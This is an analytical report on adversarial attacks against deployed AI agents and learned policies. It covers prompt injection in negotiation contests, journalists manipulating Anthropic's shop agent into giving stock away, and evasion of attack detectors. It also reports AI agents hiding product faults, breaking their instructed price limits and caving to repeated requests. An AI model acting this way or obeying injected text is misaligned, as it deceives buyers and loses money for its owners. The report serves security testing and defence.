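
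The surveillance team discussed the pattern several times from December 2007, but did not assign its own investigator to the case until February 2008. On 14 March, it halted trading in Odfjell series B because the price was swinging so much. By then, the men had been using the method for weeks or months.

Once a firm understands the weakness, it can change the program quickly, as Timber Hill did. A learned model may be harder to fix, because even after retraining it can be vulnerable to orders that work on many similar models. Firms can also limit their losses without knowing the cause, for example by stopping a program once it loses a set amount in one day. An attacker who takes only about 5,500 kroner at a time might stay below that limit for a long time.

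## Agents that negotiate and buy in natural language

Larsen and Veiby could influence Timber Hill's program only by trading with it. When a large language model runs a shop, customers can also try to persuade it with words. A customer can offer a price, tell a sad story, claim that a manager has approved a discount, or paste in lines that look like orders from the owner. All of these are permitted actions, because the chat accepts any text.

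### What changes when the move is a message

The sumo attackers directly controlled only their own joint positions. A negotiating agent receives its owner's instructions, any data it can look up, and the conversation so far. The other side writes about half of that conversation, without the physical limits the sumo attackers faced.

A message, like the social-media posts fed to trading systems, is a natural observation even if its claims are false. If a customer says a product is worthless, the agent can check that claim against the shop's own records of what it paid, which the message doesn't change.

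The victim is frozen in the sense that its network's weights usually stay fixed during a conversation. Its behaviour can still shift, because every earlier message remains part of its input. An opponent can keep trying to persuade it in one long conversation, or start a new one and try different words.

### Bargaining, lying and posing as the owner

Hard bargaining consists of offers, refusals, flattery and threats to walk away, and none of these requires lying. An agent that concedes may just be the weaker negotiator. Hard bargaining becomes an attack when it exploits a response that no competent negotiator with the same information would give, such as selling below cost because the customer has asked ten times.

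False claims about the world, such as an invented award, also deceive people and may amount to fraud. A purchase based on such a claim shows a weakness in the buying agent's software only if a person in the same job would have checked or dismissed the claim.

Prompt injection is text that poses as an instruction and is designed to target the program. A language model receives both its owner's instructions and the other side's messages as text, and may fail to tell them apart. For example, a restaurant could state in its description that the description has ended and that all shopping agents must now choose this restaurant. The sender uses a permitted channel, but the method is closer to a software exploit than to negotiation, so it is only a boundary case here.

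Bargaining can be hard to tell from lying. In an example from *Used Car Salesbots* (2026), two agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6 haggle over a kilogram of rice. The seller can go as low as $1.29, which the buyer doesn't know, and the buyer could get the rice elsewhere for $2.00, so a deal would give them 71 cents to divide. The seller offers $1.95, which would leave it with 66 of those cents and the buyer with 5, and calls this a "fair price". *Used Car Salesbots* treats the remark as misleading, but because fairness is partly a matter of opinion, the remark is less clearly a lie than a false claim that the rice had cost $1.90 would have been.

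### A contest between 253 prompt writers

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes an MIT-led competition in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Each agent negotiated with every other agent in three scenarios (the sale of a chair, a rental agreement and a job offer), for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Before the final round, participants had five days to test their instructions in two practice scenarios.

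Ordinary bargaining style affected the results. Agents told to be warm and friendly reached agreement more often but got less from each deal. Agents told to be dominant got more when they reached a deal.

Inject+Voss, the agent that claimed the most value for itself, relied partly on prompt injection. It put commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal what it was prepared to offer. If the other agent then proposed anything worse, Inject+Voss asked, "How am I supposed to do that?", a question recommended by the negotiation writer Chris Voss. Its opponents' ratings of the experience put it in the bottom 4% of all agents. These ratings counted towards the final ranking, so Inject+Voss did not win the competition.

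The overall winner planned at length before negotiating and had safeguards to stop opponents from extracting its plans. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed.

Nobody optimised these agents against one particular victim, and the organisers warned against tailoring them to the practice scenarios. But all the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, so participants practised on the same model they would face in the final. A trick that worked during practice had a good chance of working in the final, just as tricks transferred between the near-identical robots in Blockland. The competition doesn't show whether the injected commands would work on a different model.

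### Opponents that were simply stronger

An agent can lose money even if its opponent doesn't lie or look for weaknesses. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over 50 real products in electronics, vehicles and property. They gave the buyer five different budgets for each product, from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price. Both agents knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with GPT-4o.

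The table shows what happened when DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, bought from itself and from three weaker sellers. It covers 39 cases in which every pairing the researchers compared reached a deal.

| Seller | Average discount from retail price | Fall in average payment |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 6.11% | – |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.27% | 6.94% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.09% | 7.62% |
| GPT-3.5 | 17.35% | 14.13% |

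The last column is based on sale prices, although Zhu and colleagues describe it as a fall in the seller's earnings. The seller still has to pay for the goods out of that price. If a product costs the seller $80 and normally sells for $100, a 14% price cut reduces the profit from $20 to $6, or by 70%. The average payment was more than $1.2 million in every pairing, so expensive property must dominate this column. Weaker models lost less as buyers, paying 1% to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did.

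Every agent had instructions to reject deals outside its limits, but some accepted them anyway. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in 11.76% of cases as a buyer and sold below wholesale cost in 7.91% as a seller. The lowest rates were 0.36% for GPT-4o-mini as a buyer and 0.31% for o4-mini as a seller.

Some buyers with large budgets paid more than the retail price. Often, the seller had asked for the budget and the buyer had revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then moved its price towards that figure. Asking about a budget is ordinary bargaining, but a competent buyer who knew the retail price would not pay more than that, so these purchases were errors.

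### A folding bike, sold twice

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested newer models with real goods. In December 2025, 69 Anthropic employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with a budget of $100 each. The company ran four parallel markets but carried out the deals from only one. In that market, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without asking the employees to approve any of them.

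In one negotiation, both agents ran on Claude Opus 4.5:

1. The buyer's agent announced that it had up to $100 for a bike.
2. The seller's agent offered a ten-year-old folding bike that needed some repairs, for about $75.
3. The buyer's agent mentioned the tyres and the latch and offered $55.
4. The seller's agent suggested splitting the difference, which came to (75 + 55)/2 = $65, and the buyer's agent agreed.

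The buyer's agent had revealed its budget, like many of the buyers in Zhu and colleagues' study, but this time the seller did not raise its price to match. In another run, the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38, which was $27 less than the stronger agent got.

Across 161 items that sold in at least two runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were large for a market with a median price of $12. Instructions to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect once Anthropic adjusted for the higher asking prices that aggressive sellers had set.

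The opponents' only advantage was again a stronger model, and Anthropic notes that it had not made the market especially adversarial. The participants hardly noticed the difference. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus deals 4.05 on average and Haiku deals 4.06.

### Fake awards and fast replies

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, studied dishonest sellers in a simulated market built at Microsoft. Shopping agents looked for restaurants or building contractors on behalf of customers, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, and paid for an order. Some businesses had descriptions with false claims:

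- invented awards and official certificates;
- invented reviews and a claim of more than 50,000 satisfied customers;
- warnings of food poisoning at nearby restaurants.

Two other descriptions contained prompt injections. The researchers wrote all these texts for the dishonest businesses in advance and did not optimise them based on how a particular shopping agent responded.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of the texts, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash resisted most of them. GPT-4o and two smaller open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and often sent all of their payments to the manipulating business when its text contained injected instructions. Fake awards and reviews also worked well on the two smaller models. Resistance to five fixed texts is limited evidence of security, because a real attacker could rewrite a text that failed and try again.

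Replying first was the most reliable way for a seller to win an order, and it required no lying. Shopping agents accepted the first proposal they received in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never the third. GPT-4.1 was the least affected, choosing the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time when hiring contractors. If all the offers are equally good, taking the first does the customer no harm and saves time, but it becomes a weakness when the agent pays before a better offer arrives. A seller could discover this habit from a few orders and exploit it by replying quickly.

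Giving the agents more choice also made their purchases worse. Bansal, Hua and colleagues valued an order at twice its average price if it met every requirement and at nothing otherwise, then subtracted the price paid. If a customer pays $9 for a meal with an average price of $10, the benefit is $11 if the meal is suitable, and the loss is $9 if it isn't. When the search returned 100 businesses instead of three, the customers' total benefit fell by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4, by 44% with GPT-5 set to minimal reasoning, and by 4.3% with GPT-4o. An attacker might exploit this by registering many unsuitable businesses, though the experiment didn't test that.

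*Thinking Out Loud* (2026) looked for deception in negotiations where the seller knew about a transmission fault. The researchers ran 100 negotiations for each combination of models, and an automatic monitor flagged 83 to 179 deceptions per combination. The paper concludes that even the most honest agents are highly likely to deceive at least once in a negotiation. This doesn't quite follow from the counts, because several of the 83 deceptions could have happened in the same negotiation. All the seller models hid the fault when revealing it would have made their goal harder to reach, and larger models did not consistently deceive more. The sellers were dishonest but had not been optimised against a victim, and the same omission could have misled a human buyer.

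### A shop that could not refuse its customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent named Claudius ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It chose the stock, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. The customers were Anthropic employees who paid real money, and many of them enjoyed testing the agent's limits.

They mostly asked for discounts repeatedly. Claudius handed out many discount codes and let people use them to reduce prices it had already quoted. It gave away items ranging from a bag of crisps to a tungsten cube. It also sold metal cubes for less than they cost, partly because it quoted prices without checking. The shop's largest fall in value came when it bought a lot of these cubes.

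One employee asked why Claudius gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius agreed this was a problem and announced it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspects that the model's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to agree to requests. Human shopkeepers also meet persistent customers, but they would probably stop selling at a loss once someone had explained the problem.

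For the second phase of *Project Vend*, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5. According to its second report on the project (2025), Anthropic also let Claudius see what it had paid for each item, instructed it to research prices and delivery times before making an offer, and gave it an AI manager called Seymour Cash.

The shop largely stopped having weeks with a loss. After the manager arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, which also reduced revenue. The manager turned down more than 100 requests for leniency towards customers but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable in spite of the manager, which ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The company credits the new procedures with more of the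 improvement than the manager. The employees had also grown tired of asking for discounts, so the shop was under less pressure.

Employees then tried other tricks. One proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. The manager drafted terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The shop would pay the difference if the market price rose, and the employee would pay it if the price fell. At a market price of $0.80 a pound, the shop would have owed $60 (400 × $0.15), and it charged nothing for taking this risk. The manager cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts for onions. The first employee was permitted to make the proposal in the chat, even though the contract would have been unlawful.

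In another case, an employee claimed without evidence that everyone in one part of the company had voted for a name for the AI manager. Claudius accepted the claim, mistook the vote on a name for a vote on who should hold the job, and announced that an employee called Mihir was now the chief executive. The people running the project had to reverse this.

### Journalists against the vending machine

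Anthropic then let the Wall Street Journal test both versions of the shop in its newsroom. Globes' *זה מה שקרה כשסוכן AI מונה לנהל את מכונת החטיפים במשרד*, a Hebrew version of the reporter's account, covers three weeks of the test. The first version kept strictly to its rules while only a handful of staff were in the chat. The newspaper then opened the chat to almost 70 journalists.

One journalist tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, in a basement at Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius went along with the story and announced that everything would be free. The giveaway was supposed to last a day, but another journalist told Claudius that it was breaking a made-up company rule.

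The newsroom got nearly all the stock for free, including a PlayStation 5 that Claudius had bought for "marketing purposes", according to an excerpt in NextDraft's *Bottom of the News*. Claudius also ordered a live fish and offered to buy stun guns and cigarettes. The newspaper put the loss at hundreds of dollars in its headline, while Globes reports more than $1,000.

Of these cases, the newsroom test comes closest to an adversarial policy. The journalists had black-box access to one victim, could see which arguments worked, and adapted their messages over several weeks. They relied more on persistence and false stories than on text disguised as system commands. They used no training algorithm and had little need for one. A competent shopkeeper would not have given the stock away in response to such tactics, so the weakness was in the program.

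Newer models are better at running a simulated shop. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where a model runs a vending business for a simulated year, GPT-6 Astra finished with an average balance of $15,515 and Claude Opus 5 with $11,182. The balance depends on buying, planning and pricing as well as bargaining, so these scores don't show whether either model would have resisted the journalists.

### How widely companies use such agents

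Some companies used software to negotiate before the current generation of language models. Vaccaro and colleagues report that Walmart began using a system from Pactum in 2022 to renegotiate supplier contracts, which were too numerous for people to handle one by one. Inject+Voss was written by someone who reported working for a company that supplies negotiating agents to large corporations.

On the consumer side, Bansal, Hua and colleagues listed OpenAI's Operator, which could shop on websites, and Amazon's Rufus, which answered customers' questions. The designers of both products assumed in 2025 that the other side of a sale would not be an agent. More than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, had helped Google develop a protocol for payments by agents. In April 2026, Anthropic still described trade between agents as probably not far off.

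Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in Project Vend, also opened a real shop in San Francisco. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), a Claude-based agent called Luna received $100,000, a corporate credit card and two human employees. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) reports that the shop was losing money fast by September, though the headline attributes this to a lack of customers and useful goods, not manipulation. Around the same time, Andon Labs announced that it was opening its platform to others.

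By late 2026, companies were using agents for supplier contracts, customer service and shopping, and a few were letting them run small businesses. It is unclear how many of these agents could agree on a price and pay without a person's approval. That number matters most here, because an agent that can only make suggestions doesn't lose money by itself, even if another agent persuades it.

### Limits, checks and approval

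A reserve price is the lowest price a seller will accept or the highest a buyer will pay. Zhu and colleagues put these limits in the agents' instructions, but some models ignored them. A separate program could refuse any deal outside the limit, whatever the model wrote, but it needs orders in a fixed format to do this reliably. Magentic Marketplace already has such a format, since each proposal lists the items, quantities and prices, and each payment refers to one proposal.

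A reserve price limits the loss but doesn't secure a good deal. With a floor of $1.29, the rice seller could still sell for $1.30, giving the buyer 70 of the 71 cents. GPT-3.5 sold below wholesale cost in only 5.75% of cases, so a floor at wholesale cost wouldn't have prevented most of its poor deals. The limit also has to cover every way of giving money away. If it had applied only to prices in Anthropic's shop, customers could still have asked for refunds and store credit.

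Checking claims works best for facts recorded by someone other than the claimant. A shopping agent can look up a restaurant's award, and a shop agent can ask the newspaper's management about a supposed company rule. A seller's costs and lowest acceptable price are harder to check because they are usually private. If a seller doesn't mention a transmission fault, there is no claim to check, so the buyer has to ask about faults or pay for an inspection. A deception monitor might prompt the buyer to do either, but counting deceptions doesn't show that the buyer gets a better price.

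People who review an agent's deals can catch absurd decisions that the other two methods miss, such as the onion contract. They are less likely to catch slightly bad ones, since participants in Project Deal rated the weaker model's deals as fair as the stronger model's. Human approval also takes time, which is a disadvantage when agents usually accept the first offer. Using a second model to approve deals avoids the delay, but Seymour Cash approved most of the requests it should have stopped.

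A common compromise is to require approval only above a set amount. In the newsroom, a person had to approve every order at first, but later Claudius could make individual purchases of up to $80 from a starting budget of $1,000. A PlayStation 5 costs several times that limit, so either a person approved the purchase or the limit failed. Splitting the spending into smaller purchases can get around even a working limit, since twelve purchases of $80 would use $960 of the budget. The program therefore also needs a limit on total spending over a day or a week.

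## What simulated games can and cannot show about deployed systems

The journalists who emptied Anthropic's vending machine attacked a live system. Most of the trained attackers in the earlier cases practised on a copy of their victim in a simulator, under conditions researchers had chosen. Some conclusions from those experiments apply to deployed systems, but others need evidence that a simulator cannot provide.

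### What a successful attack proves

One attacker that reliably succeeds is enough to prove that a policy can fail under the test conditions. In a zero-sum game, the attacker's results can also set a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is.

Let V(π, μ) be the average result of a victim with policy π against an attacker with policy μ. Let v be the average that an equilibrium strategy would guarantee. The victim's exploitability is then

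E(π) = v − min V(π, μ),

where the minimum covers every possible attacker. A particular attacker, μ₁, cannot do better than the best possible one, so V(π, μ₁) is at least as large as the minimum. It follows that E(π) ≥ v − V(π, μ₁).

In humanoid sumo, for example, both wrestlers have the same body and task, so v is 0 if a win scores +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. One victim lost 88% of its games to the kneeling attacker. Even if it won all the others, its average score was 0.12 − 0.88 = −0.76, so its exploitability is at least 0.76 out of a maximum of 1. Gleave and colleagues measured each win rate over 1,000 games, so chance should shift the 88% figure by only about two percentage points.

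The calculation doesn't work for You Shall Not Pass, because the runner and the blocker have different tasks and nobody knows v. The runner won 14% of its games against the adversarial blocker, so its worst-case win rate is at most 14%. In principle, a perfect runner might do no better against a perfect blocker. The result still proves that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium, because at an equilibrium no other blocker could do better against this runner than the normal one.

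The masking test showed that the blocker was beatable and that the runner lost because of how it responded to the blocker's position, which the win rate alone does not show. The attacks by neutral cars and soldiers had no similar control test, so their cause remains unclear.

A failed attack proves much less than a successful one. Training humanoid attackers starting from a normal opponent did not work for Gleave and colleagues. A team that had tried only this method might have concluded that the victims were secure. A failure is more informative if the same method, with the same budget, reliably finds weaknesses in similar victims.

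Neither outcome shows how often anyone will attack, what an attack costs or how much harm it does. The blocker's 86% win rate applies only once a game has started. If a successful attack costs a company $100, an 86% success rate means an expected annual loss of $86 with one attempt a year and $860,000 with 10,000.

### Which laboratory assumptions hold elsewhere

The simulated games share convenient assumptions. In the table, "yes" means the assumption held in that case. The driving simulators are the ones Song and colleagues used to search for dangerous manoeuvres, and the swarm is the group of small robots with one traitor.

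| Assumption | Humanoids | Driving simulators | Robotaxis on streets | Robot swarm | Timber Hill | Newsroom shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The victim's policy is frozen | Yes | Yes | Between updates | Yes | For months | Network weights only |
| The attacker has unlimited trials | Yes | Yes | No | In simulation | No | Nearly |
| The attacker can tell when it wins | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
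| The attacker observes everything relevant | Mostly | Yes | No | In training | Partly | No |
| Nobody detects and stops the attack | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Mostly |
| The policy acts without safeguards | Yes | Partly | No | None reported | Unclear | No |
| Practice conditions match the real ones | Untested | Untested | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| The task is zero-sum | Yes | No | No | No | Nearly | No |

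On a real robot, the humanoid blocker's attack would have to work despite noisy sensors and imperfect motors.

When an assumption of the simulated games does not hold for a deployed system, the system is protected only against attacks that depend on that assumption. Most of the assumptions fail for robotaxis on streets, yet protesters stopped the cars with traffic cones. The protesters did not need to practice or have a complete view of the car's situation.

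One of the more realistic assumptions is that the victim's policy is frozen. *SUB-PLAY*, the study of attacks on teams of agents, gives the example of a manufacturer that sells groups of drones or legged robots. The robots' policy stays fixed between updates, which may be months or years apart. An attacker who finds a weakness in one group can use it against every customer's robots.

Changing a victim's policy doesn't always weaken an attack. In one *SUB-PLAY* experiment, the victims switched among several policies. The attack lost less than 0.3% of its effect when the attacker had trained against all of those policies, and about 13% on average when it had trained against only a third of them. The loss in the second case varied widely, and the attack sometimes got stronger.

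A victim that keeps learning can also learn the wrong things. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users taught it to write racist messages through those conversations, which were a permitted action.

Some experiments let only the attackers adapt. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the policies of the victims and all other participants stay fixed. On a real road, other drivers might change their behaviour after meeting the same strangely driven car several times.

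The absence of safeguards is harder to defend. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2024) note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study a model in isolation, although in practice it is one part of a larger system. In their survey of embodied AI, Li and colleagues emphasize how an error can spread. For example, a misclassified object can lead to a bad plan and then a dangerous action. But a later component can also stop the error, as the GPS rule did in Wong and colleagues' test when a printed pattern misled the steering network.

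### How long 20 million steps would take

Gleave and colleagues don't state how much simulated time each of their attacker's 20 million training steps covered. The standard humanoid task in OpenAI's Gym library, which also runs in MuJoCo, has one action every 0.015 seconds. If the interval was the same here, the practice lasted

20,000,000 × 0.015 = 300,000 seconds,

or about 83 hours.

The result depends on this assumption and on how many attackers someone has to train for each victim, which was five in this study.

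| Time between actions | One attacker | Five attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.015 seconds | 83 hours | 17 days |
| 0.05 seconds | 12 days | 58 days |
| 0.1 seconds | 23 days | 116 days |

These figures leave out the preparation. The researchers chose the training settings partly through a random search of 100 combinations on two of the games. At 0.015 seconds per step, 100 trials of the full 20 million steps would have taken almost a year of play, though the trials may have been shorter.

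The simulator ran eight games in parallel and finished the 20 million steps in about eight hours. An attacker with one physical victim could not speed up the practice this way, but 83 hours is not much time for someone with a strong motive. Three other obstacles could be much larger.

The first is resetting the game. If a game lasts 300 steps, or 4.5 seconds, the attacker plays about 67,000 games. In a simulator, the next game starts immediately, but someone would have to stand two physical robots back up and return them to their starting positions. At one minute each, the resets would take 46 days without a break, about 13 times as long as the games themselves.

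Damage adds to this. If one game in 500 broke a joint, the robots would need about 130 repairs before the attacker finished training.

Access may be the hardest problem, because an owner is unlikely to let a rival make its robot fall 67,000 times. An attacker who can buy the same model or download the software can practise in private. This makes an open-source Go program much easier to attack than a driving system whose software only the manufacturer has, even if both attacks would need the same number of trials.

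The attack by neutral agents took about 2 million episodes to train on one StarCraft II map. The same number of one-minute encounters with a real car would take almost four years.

These budgets apply to an algorithm that starts with no knowledge. Larsen worked out Timber Hill's rule after a few trades, and the journalist with the Soviet story needed about 140 messages. People already know how prices move or how to tell a convincing lie, so a system that takes a lot of training to attack with reinforcement learning can take little effort to attack by hand.

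### Attackers with a limited view

*SUB-PLAY* drops the assumption that the attacker observes the whole environment. It uses two simple two-dimensional games in which a team of predators chases a team of prey. The attacker controls the prey, which are faster, and the victims are predators that have learned to hunt together.

The researchers restricted the attacker's view in three ways. They hid each predator with a fixed probability, hid predators beyond a certain distance, or let a forest conceal any agent inside it. The victims still received the complete state.

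The attacker learns a separate policy for each number of predators it can observe. With three predators, it needs four policies, for seeing zero, one, two or three of them. This is difficult mainly because some of these situations are rare. If each predator is visible with probability 0.75, the attacker observes all three in 42% of steps but none in only 0.25³, or 1.6%, so it would get very little practice at acting when it can't see any predators.

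The method works in four steps:

1. The attacker estimates how often each situation occurs.
2. It saves each new experience for the policy that was in use, and sometimes also for the policies that cover similar situations. Policies with little practice receive more of these shared experiences.
3. During training, it keeps the best version of each policy.
4. During the attack, it counts the visible predators and switches to the matching policy.

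The attack reduced the victims' performance to between 52% and 59% of normal on average, depending on how the researchers restricted the view. In one setting with two prey, three predators and a 25% chance of hiding each predator, the predators caught their prey in 58% of games instead of 90%. The attack still worked when the prey could not observe the predators at all.

That last result resembles the blind humanoid blocker's success, but its cause is less clear. The prey mostly fled to the edge of the map at top speed and stayed there, which may simply be a good way for a fast animal to avoid slow hunters.

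One comparison points to a weakness in the learned predators. Predators that followed hand-written rules caught the trained prey in 31% of games and caught prey that moved in a simple fixed way in 26%. If the trained prey had just been better at escaping, both kinds of predator should have caught them less often. But the researchers did not run a masking test, so they cannot show what the learned predators were responding to.

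The experiment shows that an attacker can manage without a complete view. The attacker still needs many games against the victim and a score for its performance. The researchers suggest that future attackers might learn from recorded games instead.

### Attackers who have to stay unnoticed

None of the simulated humanoids could call for help or ban an opponent. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) studied what an attacker gives up when the victim is looking for signs of an attack. Their attacker edits the victim's observations instead of acting as an embodied opponent, but the trade-off is relevant to both kinds of attacker.

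They measure how detectable an attack is with the KL divergence, which describes how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here, the distributions are over the sequences of observations and actions that the victim experiences with and without the attack. A divergence of zero means the distributions are identical, so no statistical test can detect the attack better than chance. The attacker tries to do as much damage as possible while keeping the divergence below a chosen limit.

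In a small example, the victim is in state A one third of the time and in state B two thirds of the time, and has to choose the right action for its state. An attacker who always swaps which state the victim observes reduces its average reward from 1 to 0. But the victim then observes A two thirds of the time instead of one third, so it can notice the attack after enough rounds.

A more careful attacker always reports B when the true state is A, but reports A half the time when the true state is B. The victim then observes A in ⅔ × ½ = ⅓ of the rounds, as often as usual. The victim's average reward is 1/6, so the attacker does less damage than it could in order to stay undetectable.

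Franzmeyer and colleagues tested learned versions of this attack on four simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The victim had an automatic detector that raised a false alarm in 3% of normal runs. The detector caught two older types of attack almost every time but rarely caught the new one. When the researchers gave the attacker no credit for runs that set off the detector, the older attacks scored close to zero.

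Ten people also watched short videos of two of the tasks. They usually noticed the older attacks, but found the new attack unsuspicious about as often as a normal run. A result from so few people and such short videos is weak evidence that a trained operator would miss the attack. The attacker also had access to the rules by which the environment changes, which it needs to invent a believable sequence of observations.

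An embodied opponent's behaviour may be unusual, even though it doesn't have to invent observations. A blocker that throws itself on the ground in every game, or a pedestrian who stands in the same odd corner every day, would stand out in a record of normal behaviour. To stay hidden, the attacker would have to do these things about as often as others do, which would limit the damage. The Norwegian exchange's alarms similarly reacted to an unusual sequence of individually ordinary trades.

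Detection helps only if someone can respond in time. Franzmeyer and colleagues counted every detected attack as a complete failure, which they describe as a middle ground between no response and prosecution. But the exchange took months to stop the trading, and a robotaxi company may know immediately that someone has put a cone on its car and still need several minutes to send a person.

### What attackers do in practice

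A gradient shows how each small change to a network's input would change its output. The attacks on Atari policies used gradients to decide which pixels to brighten or darken. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems outside the laboratory mostly use much simpler methods.

In slides for a 2023 talk on the work, Apruzzese and colleagues report that they searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that involved gradients or specially optimized inputs. They then obtained data from a security company whose software uses deep learning to recognize phishing websites. In July 2022, the software was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small number of the others and found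 tricks that had been known for decades.

This evidence has two gaps. The sample includes only pages that the software was uncertain about, so it could miss the most successful attacks, which the software would confidently judge harmless. An incident database contains only attacks that someone noticed and reported. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge in the slides that they cannot yet prove their claim.

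They also describe Facebook's spam detection, which has several layers, each combining machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many test messages. The system doesn't give its verdict immediately, so a spammer may not find out which message failed or why. By contrast, an attacker in a simulated game learns the result of every game.

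In a 2021 contest, for example, teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team needed 608, and both relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winners were the last to submit and the third-placed team was the first, so counting attempts left out much of the effort, which was the time people spent thinking.

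Later papers partly support this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that nobody has concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients to evade a network intrusion detector, but it cites Apruzzese for this, so it isn't independent confirmation. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites evidence that attacks on machine-learning systems are much more common than many practitioners realize. Both claims can be true, because frequent attacks may be simple.

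Training an adversarial policy doesn't require the victim's gradients, so these findings don't rule out such attacks. But they suggest an attacker would train one only if easier methods failed. The attacks on robotaxis, Timber Hill and the newsroom shop fit this pattern, because in each case people exploited behaviour they could observe, using tricks they thought of themselves.

Raff and colleagues use a similar argument to advise most companies against making their models more robust. They compare an ordinary model with a robust one that is slightly less accurate. Suppose the ordinary model has accuracy A, attackers target a share p of its decisions, and it gets every targeted decision wrong. The robust model is then worthwhile only if it loses less than p × A in accuracy. With A = 95% and p = 1%, it must lose less than 0.95 percentage points. This calculation assumes that all errors are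 equally harmful and ignores the extra cost of training.

If an error caused by an attacker does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the loss allowed by the same equation rises to about 48 percentage points. If attackers also target only one decision in 10,000, the limit falls back to about 0.94 points. A company therefore needs realistic estimates of how often attacks occur and how much harm they do, which laboratory win rates don't provide.

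The calculation also treats the frequency of attacks as fixed. In practice, an attacker who finds a working method will use it again, as Larsen and Veiby did, and others may copy it, so a weakness that was harmless for years can become expensive within a week.

### How to test a deployed system

A good test would start with a specific claim. For example, a company might claim that a hostile passer-by who doesn't block its delivery robot's path can delay it by no more than ten minutes. Testers could check this as follows:

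1. Use the complete system, including the robot's emergency stop, its navigation rules and the staff who help it remotely. Count a delay as over only when the robot is moving again.
2. Give the attacker a fixed budget, such as 40 hours of work and 200 encounters with the robot, and record what information the attacker has.
3. Choose one attack at the end of this period and measure it in new trials. Picking the best of several attacks from the same trials that measure it would exaggerate the effect.
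4. Run the same trials with a person who behaves strangely but has not adapted to the robot.
5. When the attack begins, hand control in some of the trials to a skilled human operator who receives only the robot's sensor data.
6. Try the attack on a software version that the attacker has never met.
7. Let the company repair the weakness, then test both the old attack and a new one developed with the same budget.

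The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Trial | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Ordinary passers-by | 1 minute |
| Strange behaviour without adaptation | 3 minutes |
| Adapted attack | 14 minutes |
| Adapted attack, human operator in control | 5 minutes |
| Adapted attack, unseen software version | 9 minutes |
| Old attack after the repair | 2 minutes |
| New attack after the repair | 11 minutes |

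The adapted attack causes 11 minutes more delay than strange behaviour alone, so adapting to the robot makes a large difference. The human operator also loses 5 minutes, which leaves 9 minutes due to the robot's own decisions. The attack still works on the unseen version, though less well, so a routine software update would not stop it.

The repair stops the known attack, but a new one still causes a delay of more than ten minutes. If the testers had only repeated the old attack, the company's claim would have seemed true. Gleave and colleagues' retrained runner would also have passed such a test.

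The number of trials matters too. If delays typically vary by about ten minutes from one trial to the next, an average over 100 trials is accurate to within about two minutes. That is enough to distinguish an average delay of 14 minutes from one of 5, but not to establish that an average of 11 is above the ten-minute limit. Establishing that would take about 400 trials, preferably more, to make the average accurate to within one minute.

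Simulators are still useful for finding attacks to try, especially where a real failure could injure someone. A team could search for dangerous manoeuvres in simulation, then repeat the most promising ones on a closed track with a dummy car. If the manoeuvres failed against the real car, their success in simulation would be little evidence about its safety on the road. But the team would also have to let the attacker adapt to the real car before concluding anything from that failure.

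The company would need records from normal operation to estimate how often such attacks happen. These should include failed attempts and unexplained delays, because a successful attacker may look like an ordinary pedestrian who happened to stand in the wrong place.
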